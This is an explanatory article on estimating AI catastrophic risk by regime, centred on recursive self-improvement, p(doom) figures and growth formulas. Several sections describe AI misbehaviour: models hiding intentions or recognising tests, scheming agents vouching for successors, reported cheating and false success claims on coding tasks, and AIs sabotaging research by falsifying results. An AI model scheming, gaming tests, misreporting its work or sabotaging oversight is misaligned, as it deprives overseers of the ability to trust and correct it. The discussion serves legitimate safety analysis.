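# Regime-dependent estimates of catastrophic risk from AI: how to form them and how to communicate them

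## What it means for a risk estimate to depend on the regime

A regime-dependent estimate of catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) gives different probabilities of disaster under different conditions. In the current debate, the condition that matters most is whether the next AI system is built by people with AI assistance or by AI systems more or less alone. Someone who thinks the danger is small in the first case and large in the second can believe both that today's AI is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe and that AI may well cause one within ten years.

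Evan Hubinger took this position publicly on 8 September 2026. He leads alignment science at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models; alignment is the work of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. His colleague Jacob Coxon had resigned and written on X that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Hubinger agreed. "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade," he wrote, according to Fox LA's *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*, and he added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability in almost every intellectual task. But he also wrote, "I think the risk from present models is low," and said he was worried about "superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement". Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* pointed out that the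 figure is his own, not Anthropic's.

The posts caused public alarm, but they are consistent. An engineer can say that a half-built dam poses almost no flood danger to the town below it, and also that the town has a one-in-ten chance of a flood within the decade, because the reservoir will fill in the fourth year. Hubinger's "low" refers to the risk from existing models, and his ">10%" to the risk over ten years in which companies will build others, perhaps by very different means.

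A regime is a set of conditions under which the level and causes of risk stay roughly the same, so that one estimate can describe it. Assessments of present models cover less than a whole regime. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed the models that Anthropic had in use in summer 2025. It found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that those models would act on their own, against their developers' intentions, in ways that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. This finding covers only those models and one cause of harm, and it stops applying when the next model arrives. In August 2026 Anthropic again rated the risk low, but with less confidence than before, according to The AZB's *Anthropic Safety Researcher Warns AI Could Pose Existential Risk*.

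### Recursive self-improvement, from 1965 to the present

The classic argument for an "intelligence explosion" comes from the British mathematician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines, which could design better ones still. Good concluded that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. He called such a machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

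Good's argument supports less than he claimed. Even if a machine can design a better one, the improvement could be small or take a long time, and each round might gain less than the one before. Yudkowsky quotes Good's paragraph at the start of *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* and notes that many people have since questioned its certainty. The proviso about docility has held up better, since it is more or less what alignment researchers now work on.

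Great skill at AI research would be enough for recursive self-improvement (RSI) as the term is now used, even if the AI did not beat people at everything. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, defines RSI as an AI system's "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor", and adds that AI has not reached that point. RSI could therefore begin before superintelligence exists, and lead to it. Good put the ultraintelligent machine first and the explosion after it.

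The pace of AI progress has different limits when AI speeds up human researchers than when it builds its successor alone. Because AI already accelerates its own research, Anthropic thinks the industry is probably heading toward a future in which AI does most of the engineering and runs most of the experiments, while people still choose the research directions and judge the results. People would still limit the pace in that future, because speeding up one part of a process shifts the delay to the parts that stay slow. Anthropic has already found that its staff cannot review code as fast as its models write it. Under full recursive self-improvement (RSI), people would mostly check the work, and the pace would depend on the supply of computing power and how quickly AI systems find more efficient methods.

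Some cases fall awkwardly between regimes. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) recalls an October 2026 working group that was asked to list the conditions under which it would make sense to go ahead with recursive self-improvement (RSI). The members soon found that they had to define the term. Conitzer observes that if a process counts as RSI even when people still perform some of the steps, then RSI already seems to be under way. If instead the AI does all the work and people only supply hardware and approve each proposal, they might eventually stop understanding what they approve and carry on because the AI argues that it is safe.

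In the stricter sense, which fits Hubinger's worry, recursive self-improvement (RSI) means that AI systems design and build more capable successors, which do the same in turn, with little or no human work. AI development crosses the boundary into a new regime when this process becomes self-sustaining. AI-assisted research, however fast, falls before that boundary.

### What counts as a catastrophe, and by when

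Catastrophe is a broad term that includes global harm from which humanity might recover. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, restrain or switch off the AI systems on which their future depends. A permanent loss of control is an existential catastrophe even if everyone survives.

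Hubinger wrote about extinction. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI and joined its board in September 2026, distinguished loss of control from death. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* quotes him as writing that if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expects them to "permanently lose control of it", and that most people "could die" if that happens.

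Christiano's older figures show how far the wording can move a number. In a podcast in 2023, TechRadar's *Will AI spell doom for humanity?* reported, he gave a chance of 10–20% for an AI takeover that leaves many or most people dead, and about 50% for doom shortly after AI reaches human level. He also gave a finer breakdown that spring:

| Outcome | Christiano's probability |
|---|---|
| Most humans die because of an AI takeover, within ten years of powerful AI | 11% |
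| Most humans die from any cause, within ten years of powerful AI | 20% |
| AI systems take over, whether or not people die | 22% |
| Humanity irreversibly damages its future in some way, within ten years of powerful AI | 46% |

A journalist could have reported any of Christiano's four estimates as his estimate of "the risk from AI", although the largest is about four times the smallest. None of them is an estimate of extinction risk, because by "most" he meant more than half.

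The deadline matters as much. A catastrophe within ten years is also a catastrophe within fifty, so the probability cannot fall as the period grows. The starting date matters too. Christiano's ten years begin whenever someone builds AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete, whereas Hubinger's began in September 2026. To turn Christiano's numbers into a forecast for a calendar decade, one would have to estimate how likely such AI is to arrive in that decade, and how early. Hubinger's number already reflects his own estimates of these, which he did not state.

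### Degrees of belief, with and without a condition

All these figures are subjective probabilities, which measure how strongly a person believes that something will happen, on a scale from 0 (certainly not) to 1 (certainly). Someone who gives an event a 10% probability thinks it is about as likely as drawing the only red ball from a bag of ten. For common events, we can check such beliefs against the record. If a weather forecaster is good, it rains on about a tenth of the days when she gave a 10% chance of rain.

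Estimates of the risk that AI will cause human extinction can't be checked against past outcomes. In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, software engineer Jake Gold (2026) argues that the public hears "10%" from a senior researcher and takes it for an expert estimate, although no one has observed an extinction caused by AI and no field has a record of predicting one. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who has put the risk at 10–20%, told CNN that anyone who gives such a probability is "really just making a wild guess" (Axios, *Here's how AI could kill us all*).

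Gold is right about the missing record, and a stranger has good reason to treat the figures as rough. But they are still somewhat useful, because they show disagreements that the word "possible" would hide. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 10% and one who puts it at one in a million disagree about something that affects what companies should build.

A conditional probability is the probability of one thing assuming another is true. A given city-dweller's chance of drowning this year is tiny, but it would be high if he fell off a ship in a storm. That high conditional probability is no reason to think he will ever board a ship. Conditional risk is the probability of catastrophe given a stated regime. Someone can think this risk is very high for the regime after the boundary and also think that nobody will reach that regime.

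A risk estimate can depend on how much effort people make to prevent the outcome. Christiano estimated a 15% chance that AI systems built by humans take over, taking into account that people will try to prevent it. He put the chance at about 50% if nobody tries.

### The basic formula

With two regimes, the conditional risks combine as follows:

P = w1 × p1 + w0 × p0

- P is the headline estimate, the probability of catastrophe within the chosen period.
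- w1 is the regime weight of the world after the boundary: the probability that AI development crosses the boundary within the period.
- p1 is the conditional risk in that case: the probability of catastrophe within the period, given that the crossing happens.
- w0 is the probability that no crossing happens within the period, and equals 1 − w1.
- p0 is the probability of catastrophe within the period, given no crossing.

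This is the ordinary rule for adding up the ways an event can happen. It holds only if every possible future falls under exactly one of the two regimes, and if P, p1 and p0 all refer to the same outcome and the same deadline. Someone who takes p1 from a survey about loss of control and p0 from a report about extinction gets a number that is not an estimate of the probability of either outcome.

The formula classifies each period as a whole. If RSI takes off in the sixth year of a decade, the entire decade counts as a crossing, including the quiet early years. Companies still release stronger models during a decade without a crossing, and p0 has to cover all ten years. Hubinger's "low" is therefore not a value for p0, because he was talking about models that already exist. Someone could agree with him about those models and still think p0 is considerable, for instance because of what people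 might do with better models in 2033.

Hubinger's ">10%" is a value for P. He did not publish the other terms, but the formula limits them. If nearly all the danger he sees comes from RSI, as his posts suggest, then w0 × p0 is close to zero and w1 × p1 must be more than 10%. Neither w1 nor p1 can be greater than 1, so each must also be more than 10%. His posts don't narrow them further. Someone who thinks RSI is almost certain but usually survivable can arrive at the same P as someone who thinks it is unlikely but usually fatal, and the two would want different things done. As MyJoyOnline noted, Hubinger did not explain how AI would kill everyone, so the causes behind his p1 are also unknown.

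Even p1 is an average over very different futures, because crossing the boundary changes the conditions of the risk without settling the outcome. Conitzer writes that the process might fizzle out and leave AI that is somewhat better than before. He distinguishes three possibilities if it takes off: AI that is much stronger but stays mostly within the digital world, AI that acts in the physical world for reasons people can follow, and AI that thinks in concepts people cannot grasp at all. He doubts that anyone has worked out which to expect.

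### p(doom)

Most public estimates include none of this and go by the name "p(doom)", shorthand for a person's best guess at the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. The term appears to come from a 2009 comment on LessWrong, an internet forum about reasoning and AI. Newspapers began using it in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4.

Some people use p(doom) to mean the probability of extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society, according to Axios. The same article reports estimates of 99.99% from the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, around 20% from Elon Musk, and 10–25% from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, for a "catastrophic outcome". These estimates may differ partly because people disagree about how dangerous AI is and partly because they are answering different questions. Lists of p(doom) figures,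 for example, put Hubinger's estimate, which covers ten years, beside estimates that run to 2100 or assume superintelligence already exists.

An unconditional figure also hides the source of a disagreement. Two people who give 5% and 40% may agree about what would follow RSI and differ only on whether it will happen this decade. Evidence about the pace of AI research could then bring their estimates closer. If they differ on p1 instead, such evidence will not help much, and they will have to argue about alignment.

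Deep uncertainty exists when experts cannot agree on the right model, the probabilities or how to value the outcomes. The regime after the boundary probably fits this definition, because nobody has observed it and, in Conitzer's view, nobody yet has a clear framework for thinking about what it would bring.

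## Why self-improvement might or might not change the risk sharply

Nobody has yet seen an AI system build its own successor without people, so the claim that this would sharply raise the risk rests on argument. Its supporters expect that safety tests would stop being informative, that people could no longer check the work, and that AI would take over the research meant to keep AI safe. Other writers doubt that this step matters so much, because AI might avoid improving itself or might cause a catastrophe without self-improvement.

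### Safety tests on weak AI

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of superintelligence since the early 2000s, and Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. They divide the history of AI in two. Before some point, AI is too weak to kill everyone or to stop people from changing its goals. After that point, it would succeed if it tried. On the book's website, in *A Closer Look at Before and After*, they argue that this makes alignment unlike almost any other kind of engineering:

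1. People can safely test alignment methods only on AI that could not overpower them.
2. The methods must also work on AI that could.
3. AI that could overpower people has an option that weaker AI lacks, and its internal workings will probably differ as well.
4. If the methods fail on such AI, nobody survives to correct them.

They conclude that good results on weak AI are poor evidence about strong AI, no matter how careful the tests are. They compare this to planning to make a co-worker called Bob dictator of your country. You could first let him play dictator of a small town, but his good behaviour there would prove little, because the townspeople could still beat him up and refuse him the real job.

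Researchers might try to trick an AI into thinking it had a real chance to seize power. But to know whether the trick had worked, they would need a theory of how the AI thinks, and the only full test of that theory is to give an AI the real chance. This is even harder with successors built by AI, since they may think differently from any system people have studied.

The best reply is that AI will gain power in steps rather than jump from harmless to all-powerful. Boaz Barak, who works on alignment at OpenAI, made this case in the LessWrong discussion under *A non review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He wrote that one AI will do an intern's work, a later one will manage other AIs, and others might run a town and then a province before any runs a country. People would learn nothing along the way only if every AI hid its intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at other tasks,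 which Barak finds very unlikely. He expects AI to cause harms that grow from one generation to the next, so a final catastrophe would come only after people had failed to deal with many smaller ones.

On this view, researchers only have to predict the next model from the last few, which is much easier than predicting a superintelligence from a chatbot. Barak still thinks that current alignment methods will stop working as AI advances and that researchers need to develop new ones.

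Other participants answered that smooth progress in ability can still produce a sudden change in behaviour. In one example, an AI's estimate of its chance of seizing power rises by one percentage point a day, and the AI acts once the estimate reaches 23%. It behaves well for 22 days, and researchers see no sign that it will act on the 23rd. Barak objected that such an AI would have many copies, and that people would probably catch some of them. Another participant feared that the measured rate of misbehaviour could fall to zero while the underlying problem remains, because models get better at recognising tests and companies train away each fault they find.

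Barak's small-steps reply is convincing for AI development today, when companies release each model to the public and have months to learn from its failures, but less so for RSI. Barak himself considers it risky for a company without competitors to use its AI only internally. A company that let AI build several generations of successors in its own data centre over a few weeks would come close to that. Outsiders would see few of the small failures, and staff would have little time to study them. So even someone who accepts Barak's reply has a reason to expect more danger after the boundary.

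Yudkowsky and Soares, however, draw their line at AI capable of a takeover, which is different from the RSI boundary. People could build such an AI without RSI, and an AI could begin to improve itself long before it could take over. In *Do you see alignment as all-or-nothing?*, also on the book's website, they point out that the AI in their fictional takeover is not far beyond human ability. They guess that machine intelligence has threshold effects, but say that their case does not depend on this. Their argument therefore raises p1, the conditional risk after the boundary, only if RSI is what makes AI capable of a takeover. If people build such an AI first, it raises p0.

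The argument that the tests may not carry over also falls short of the near-certainty in the book's title. To conclude that everyone dies, one must add that methods nobody could test in advance almost always fail. An untested method might work, and a participant in the LessWrong discussion remarked that a machine built in America usually works in Australia. The book's thesis, quoted in *IABIED Book Review*, is that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques". The philosopher William MacAskill, who had criticised the book, explained in the comments on *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that he had not been arguing against a 10% chance of ruin, because the book claims much more than that. Lawfare's review lists the difficulty of alignment among the questions that Yudkowsky and Soares leave open. Barnett, Erdil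 and Besiroglu (2025), replying to critics who say their AI work will destroy the world, complain that the book relies on parables where it needs evidence.

### Human checking and the speed of development

A separate argument concerns speed:

1. People can find and correct faults in AI only as fast as they can examine it.
2. As long as people do some of the necessary work, development has to wait for them. After the boundary it does not.
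3. A fault in a more capable AI can do more damage.

If these premises are true, people lose most of their chance to catch faults at about the time when the faults become most dangerous.

A rule from computing called Amdahl's law shows why the last bit of human work matters so much. If AI makes a share *a* of the work *k* times faster, the whole process becomes 1 / ((1 − a) + a/k) times faster. Suppose AI does its share fifty times faster than people would:

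| Share of the work that AI does | Speed of the whole process |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times faster |
| 90% | 8.5 times faster |
| 99% | 34 times faster |
| 100% | 50 times faster |

When AI takes over nine-tenths of the work, development becomes 8.5 times faster. Someone who sees this could easily underestimate what happens when AI takes over the last tenth, which probably includes much of the checking.

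People might also remain formally involved in the process but defer to the AI. Conitzer compares them with a judge deciding on bail after software has labelled the defendant "high-risk". If experienced judges already tend to defer to fairly simple software on a familiar question, engineers will find it hard to overrule a superhuman AI that vouches for an even more capable one.

The reply is that other things will slow development once people no longer do. Computing power is the most obvious bottleneck, since even a brilliant AI researcher has to wait for experiments to run. If this waiting takes up a fifth of the time and AI cannot shorten it, the whole process can become at most five times faster. In its 2026 essay on recursive self-improvement, Anthropic adds that chip production, power grids and the connections between chips could slow progress, although it thinks a stall is unlikely.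 Institutions also limit the pace of change outside the laboratory: "More intelligence can't learn what a drug does over decades of use," and it can't bring an election forward.

Institutional delays, such as long drug trials and fixed election dates, give society time to adjust to new products, but they don't slow an AI that is designing its successor in a data centre. Anthropic accepts this, and imagines ordinary life moving slowly while "the laboratory upstream runs at the speed of compute". A shortage of chips does slow this research, but even at only five times today's speed, a year of research would fit into about ten weeks, and people would have to check the results in that time.

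AI can help with the checking. Claude now automatically reviews proposed changes to Anthropic's code, and the company found that such reviews would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. But people who rely on an AI reviewer need to know whether they can trust it.

### Alignment research by AI

Some researchers want AI to take over most alignment research too. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the AI Security Institute, a British government body, explain how this could go wrong even if no AI tries to sabotage the work. In the plan they examine, people first make sure that an initial AI system, Agent 0, is not scheming (strategically pursuing a hidden objective). Agent 0 then helps them gather evidence about Agent 1. If the evidence looks good enough, Agent 1 joins the work of assessing Agent 2, and so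 on up to superintelligence. Supporters hope that if each agent is only slightly more capable than the last, the older one can do the research needed to align the newer one.

Each round ends with a safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next agent is not scheming. Bowkis and colleagues argue roughly as follows:

1. The assessment depends on judgements that people cannot reliably check, such as what a model's honesty in a test implies about its behaviour elsewhere.
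2. Developers train research agents to produce work that people approve of, so the remaining errors tend to be the ones that people miss.
3. If an assessment is too optimistic, developers may put a misaligned AI to work before anyone finds the mistake.
4. That AI then helps to assess its own successor.

An error can therefore pass from one generation to the next while everyone involved feels confident.

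The assessment can be wrong even if every piece of research behind it is sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each suggest the next agent is not scheming, but that all assume the same theory of how AI models behave. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose you start with a 50% chance that the agent is scheming, and each paper doubles the odds that it is safe. If the papers are independent, the chance of scheming drops to about 0.1%. But suppose there is a 20% chance that the shared theory is false, in which case the papers are worthless and you are back at 50%. The overall chance of scheming is then about 10%, a hundred times higher.

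Human researchers make mistakes of this kind too. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI's mistakes to be harder to find, because copies of one model share the same blind spots, because there will be far more research to read, and because AI makes mistakes that a person would not. An agent might save a test for scemming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test to the model being tested. They also cite AI companies' own reports on how recent models handled impossible coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of samples. People can still catch most such behaviour fairly easily.

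In most sciences, later work exposes earlier mistakes. Physicists believed for decades in the aether, a substance that was supposed to carry light waves, until experiments and a better theory led them to give it up. Alignment researchers may not get that chance, because a misaligned AI could do irreparable harm before they discover their error. Repeated handovers increase the risk. If each had an independent 2% chance of going wrong, the chance of at least one failure in twenty would be about one in three. Twenty generations might take people many years, but AI might get through them much faster after the boundary.

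The main argument for automating alignment research is that people may have no better option. If AI speeds up the rest of AI development while people do all the alignment work, alignment will fall further behind. AI has also done well at some of this work. Anthropic gave Claude agents the problem of using a weaker model to supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had spent about a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between what the weak model could do alone and what the strong one could do when trained on correct answers. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, with about $18,000 of computing. Anthropic hopes that well-aligned models might solve alignment problems that people have failed to solve, or be wise enough to stop development if they cannot.

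However, people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules in that experiment, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models. The agents could measure their progress against a score. Bowkis and colleagues worry about tasks that have no reliable score, so the experiment is only weak evidence against their concern.

Bowkis and colleagues see two possible remedies. Developers could train agents on tasks that people can check and hope that the skill carries over to harder tasks, but they would need a way to judge the harder tasks to find out whether it had. Or people could break a hard judgement into smaller ones, for example by having two AI systems debate until a judge only needs to settle one disputed point. The smaller answers are then difficult to combine when their errors are linked, as in the case of the ten papers. Bowkis and colleagues regard these as unsolved problems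 that deserve more research, and they do not claim that the plan is bound to fail.

Conitzer, who is more sceptical, welcomes some help from AI but thinks that fully automated alignment research is almost a contradiction in terms. Once people hand over everything, building the automated researcher will have been their last piece of alignment work, and he doubts that they would get it right. Barak is confident in small steps, but he too holds in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) that an "AI scientist" will not solve the problem.

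This argument suggests that the risk rises gradually, starting before the boundary. Early on, people still set the goals and assemble the safety assessments. Later, as Bowkis and colleagues picture it, they are more like a funding body reviewing the results of its grants. The risk would jump at the boundary only if people gave up most of their remaining judgement there.

### Whether AI would want to improve itself

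Many accounts of AI risk assume that an AI able to improve itself would do so, because greater ability helps with almost any goal. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, disagrees. Salib, a law professor in Houston, takes the usual reasons for people to fear advanced AI and applies them to AI itself:

1. A more capable AI is a danger to anyone whose goals it does not share, including a less capable AI.
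2. An AI that builds a better one cannot be sure that the new one will share its goals, because alignment is about as hard for AI as it is for people.
3. An AI capable of improving itself would probably understand this.
4. A few such AIs could agree to hold back, perhaps by showing one another their code.

He concludes that an AI is somewhat unlikely to improve itself even once it can. This holds whether or not the AI has feelings, as long as it acts as if it had weighed the danger.

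Salib argues that an AI may not be able to simply copy its goal into its successor, because training often leaves an AI with goals that differ from those its designers wrote down. He cites an experiment in which researchers trained an AI to open chests with keys, in a setting where there were always more chests than keys. When they then gave it twice as many keys as chests, it collected all the keys it could before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. An AI that learned its goals in this way can't easily find them in its own workings, so it can't reliably pass them on.

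Salib thinks the risk depends heavily on the order in which AI learns to recognise the danger of self-improvement, to improve itself and to align its successors. He expects AI to acquire the abilities in that order, because most people can understand the danger, only a few can improve the most advanced AI, and nobody has solved alignment. Progress would then stall at roughly human level while AI worked on alignment, and people would have a fair chance of solving it first. If alignment were easier than self-improvement, AI would have no reason to pause, but people could also expect to solve alignment soon.

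The problem with this argument is that AI may not get to choose whether it is improved. In May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase, because Anthropic's staff gave it the work. Salib allows for this. He predicts a plateau only if AI gets to decide, and he warns that people could push AI beyond human level. An AI with no goals of its own to protect would have no reason to refuse. An AI that did have such goals might still accept improvements that seemed safe, such as faster chips or copies that it deletes after each task. Salib replies that copies can become rivals and that people would probably notice an AI building a chip factory. But an AI inside a large company would not need to build one, because the company buys chips anyway.

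Salib suggests that AI systems that refuse to improve themselves might also stop people from building better ones, by spoiling data, adding bugs to code or falsifying results. People would then have lost control of part of their research, even if the sabotage prevented something worse.

In the basic formula, Salib's argument lowers w1, the probability of crossing the boundary. It does not lower p1 and might raise it. If cautious AI systems hold back from improving themselves, a larger share of the remaining crossings will be cases in which people pushed for faster progress, or in which AI had learned to align its successors with its own goals instead of ours.

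### Catastrophe without self-improvement

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) questions whether an existential catastrophe has to be sudden. Kasirzadeh calls the usual view the decisive hypothesis, in which an abrupt, large-scale event wipes out humanity or ruins its prospects for good. The philosopher Toby Ord includes this in his definition of a catastrophe as "a single decisive event". Kasirzadeh's alternative is the accumulative hypothesis, in which many smaller disruptions weaken society over time until a further shock causes a collapse from which it cannot recover.

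The disruptions she has in mind, such as propaganda, cyberattacks, mass surveillance and the loss of jobs to automation, already exist in some form. People can survive each of them, but together, even without RSI or superintelligence, they could do more damage than the sum of their separate effects. For example, a public that no longer trusts any news is harder to calm after a cyberattack on the banks, and a government struggling with both may not cope with an ordinary recession.

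If Kasirzadeh is right, p0 could be considerable even if no company ever comes near the boundary. The risk would also rise within the regime, because accumulating damage would make collapse more likely each year even if AI itself stayed the same. Multiplying this year's risk by ten would therefore underestimate the risk over the decade.

Kasirzadeh describes one way catastrophe could happen but does not estimate how likely it is. Societies also repair themselves, as when banks fix their security or voters throw out bad governments. Her hypothesis requires the damage to build up faster than people can repair it and the collapse to be permanent, which is a demanding requirement. She gives good reason to set p0 above zero, but not to set it as high as p1.

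Catastrophes can be gradual or sudden on either side of the boundary. Before it, terrorists could cause a sudden catastrophe with AI that people had built. After it, people could gradually lose control. Anthropic considers it possible that the rare misalignment in today's models will compound as those models build their successors, "growing more frequent but less understood until we lose control of ...".

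### Different worlds after RSI

People who disagree about the risk after RSI may be picturing different things. Conitzer noticed this at an October 2026 event organised by FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit, in a working group that tried to list conditions for going ahead with RSI. One person left because he could not imagine any reasonable list. The others were sceptical too, but over two sessions they filled a spreadsheet with conditions. Some were practical, such as fixing weaknesses in computer security. Others were enormous, such as deeply understanding how to align advanced AI with the good of humanity. One was that the AI must not take over most of the universe by sending out space probes, and Conitzer does not think this was a joke.

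Conitzer believes the conditions varied so widely because the members had different outcomes in mind. He distinguishes three, and thinks each calls for different precautions. Better computer security, including for automated laboratories, would be a sensible preparation for AI that stays mostly within the digital world. It would be far from enough if AI went on to run robot factories and build new ones. In the third outcome, people could not grasp the AI's concepts, so they could not even give it useful guidance. Conitzer compares this with asking your dog whether you should move to Japan or Turkey. The dog can show you that it wants its dinner, but it can't understand the choice, and even after the move it will know little about what has happened.

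The writers in this debate differ in the same way. Conitzer observes that Anthropic's essay does not describe AI beyond human understanding, and perhaps not even AI that acts widely in the physical world. In Yudkowsky and Soares's story, the AI begins to think in something like its own language, and safeguards designed to detect dangerous thoughts stop working.

Two people could therefore give the same probability of catastrophe after RSI while imagining quite different events. One might be willing to go ahead once computer systems were secure, while the other might know of no precaution that would be enough. Conitzer was not satisfied with the simpler conditions on the spreadsheet. He wants people to be able to think clearly about which of these outcomes to expect before anyone starts RSI.

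## How to draw the boundary between regimes

A regime-dependent estimate is only as clear as the boundary between the regimes. The basic formula requires every possible future to fall under exactly one regime. Conditions within each regime must also be similar enough for a single estimate to cover them. To use the division, people must be able to tell from evidence which regime they are in.

A boundary between regimes should be easy to check and should separate futures that differ in risk. Anyone can check whether it rains in London on New Year's Day 2030, but rainy and dry futures both range from a halt in AI research to superintelligence. Recursive self-improvement matters to the risk, but people disagree about when it has begun.

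### How a vague boundary spoils an estimate

Cunningham (2026), in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, collected definitions of the term from six decades. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has used two. Under his "maximalist" definition, an AI can design its own successor unaided. Under his "prosaic" definition, AI makes the laboratories more productive at a compounding rate. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, applies the term even when people do almost all of the work, or when the gains soon run out. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, found that the field uses the same terms for very different ambitions, from a model that revises its own answers to AI that conducts AI research.

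Suppose a forecaster holds these beliefs about the next ten years (the numbers are invented):

| Future | Probability | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| AI gives research no compounding speed-up | 20% | 1% |
| AI gives research a compounding speed-up, but people remain necessary | 50% | 4% |
| AI builds its successors alone | 30% | 30% |

Her headline estimate is about 11%. If someone asks her for the risk given RSI, she can honestly answer 30% in Clark's maximalist sense or 14% in his prosaic sense. Suppose a journalist reads that she puts the risk given RSI at 30% and the chance of RSI at 80%. He multiplies the two and reports a risk of at least 24%, more than twice her own estimate, although she gave both numbers in good faith.

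The researcher Ajeya Cotra has proposed three sharper milestones that apply to any line of work. At "adequacy", AI can just about keep the work going without people. At "parity", removing the AI would slow progress more than removing the people. At "supremacy", removing the people would speed progress up. But AI research could pass all three milestones while progress slowed, because none of them measures how much each generation of AI contributes to the next.

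### Returns to research effort

The main formal proposal puts the boundary at a threshold in a feedback loop in which more capable AI makes AI research more productive, and the research produces more capable AI. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that such a loop does not by itself imply runaway growth. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) therefore avoid the term "recursive self-improvement" in their models and ask when AI progress becomes a "self-sustaining acceleration". They mean that AI is enough to keep AI progress accelerating even if the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power stop growing.

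The simplest case is a laboratory where AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Its algorithmic efficiency is the amount of capability it gets from a given amount of computing. Each round then goes as follows:

1. The AI researchers double efficiency, so the same chips can run twice as many of them.
2. Twice as many researchers work faster, but less than twice as fast, because some duplicate each other's work.
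3. The next doubling takes more work, because the easy ideas have gone.

Progress accelerates if the gain in speed outweighs the extra work. Suppose that doubling the workforce makes research 1.5 times as fast. If the next doubling of efficiency takes 1.25 times as much work, it takes only 1.25 / 1.5, or 83%, of the time. If it takes 1.8 times as much work, it takes 20% longer. Starting from a doubling that takes a year, the two laboratories soon diverge:

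| Doubling of efficiency | Each takes 1.25 times the work of the last | Each takes 1.8 times the work of the last |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2nd | 10 months | 14.4 months |
| 3rd | 8.3 months | 17.3 months |
| 4th | 6.9 months | 20.7 months |
| 5th | 5.8 months | 24.9 months |

Economists write the same thing with a formula that Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

rate of improvement = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

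- A is algorithmic efficiency.
- L is the amount of research labour.
- δ is a constant for the productivity of each researcher.
- λ, which is at most 1, measures how much extra researchers add despite duplication.
- β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find.

If AI supplies all the labour, L is the computing power multiplied by A. As Ord shows, the rate of improvement then depends on A raised to the power 1 + λ − β. Growth is faster than exponential when this power is above 1, that is, when λ is greater than β. The ratio λ / β, called the returns to research effort or *r*, is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort, if progress keeps a steady pace. In the example, *r* is about 1.8 for the laboratory that speeds up and 0.7 for the one that slows down.

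*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI. If *r* stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half. But these estimates are very uncertain and come from limited data on past research. Nobody knows whether the same pattern would hold for millions of AIs doing research.

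In the left-hand column of the table, the waiting times never add up to more than 72 months, however many doublings one includes, so the formula predicts infinitely many doublings within six years. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this. The time for each trip around the loop would have to shrink towards zero, but training a frontier model can take three months or more. He expects faster-than-exponential progress to end once developers can no longer shorten each trip. An *r* above 1 therefore predicts acceleration only for as long as conditions allow, though that could still be long enough to change the world.

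### The threshold while people still do some of the work

Cunningham and colleagues give a more general condition, which also covers laboratories where people still do part of the research. They state it in elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage by which one thing changes when another rises by 1%. Progress in algorithms sustains its own acceleration if

e1 + e2 × e3 > 1

- e1 is the elasticity of new improvements to existing efficiency, and equals 1 − β in Jones's formula.
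- e2 is the elasticity of new improvements to AI capability.
- e3 is the elasticity of AI capability to algorithmic efficiency.

In the laboratory that speeds up, e1 is 0.68 and the product of the other two is 0.58, so the total is 1.26. If people still did much of the work there, so that doubling efficiency made research only 1.2 times as fast instead of 1.5, the product would drop to 0.26 and the total to 0.94. Each doubling would then take 4% longer than the last, even though ideas would be no harder to find than before.

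Cunningham and colleagues estimate how close the industry is to a self-sustaining loop. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI into one score. They assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been tripling each year, which puts the return to research at about 1. Making algorithms 2.7 times as efficient adds about 6.5 points to the index, so the loop sustains itself only if each extra point raises research effort by at least about 15% (1/6.5). For comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7.

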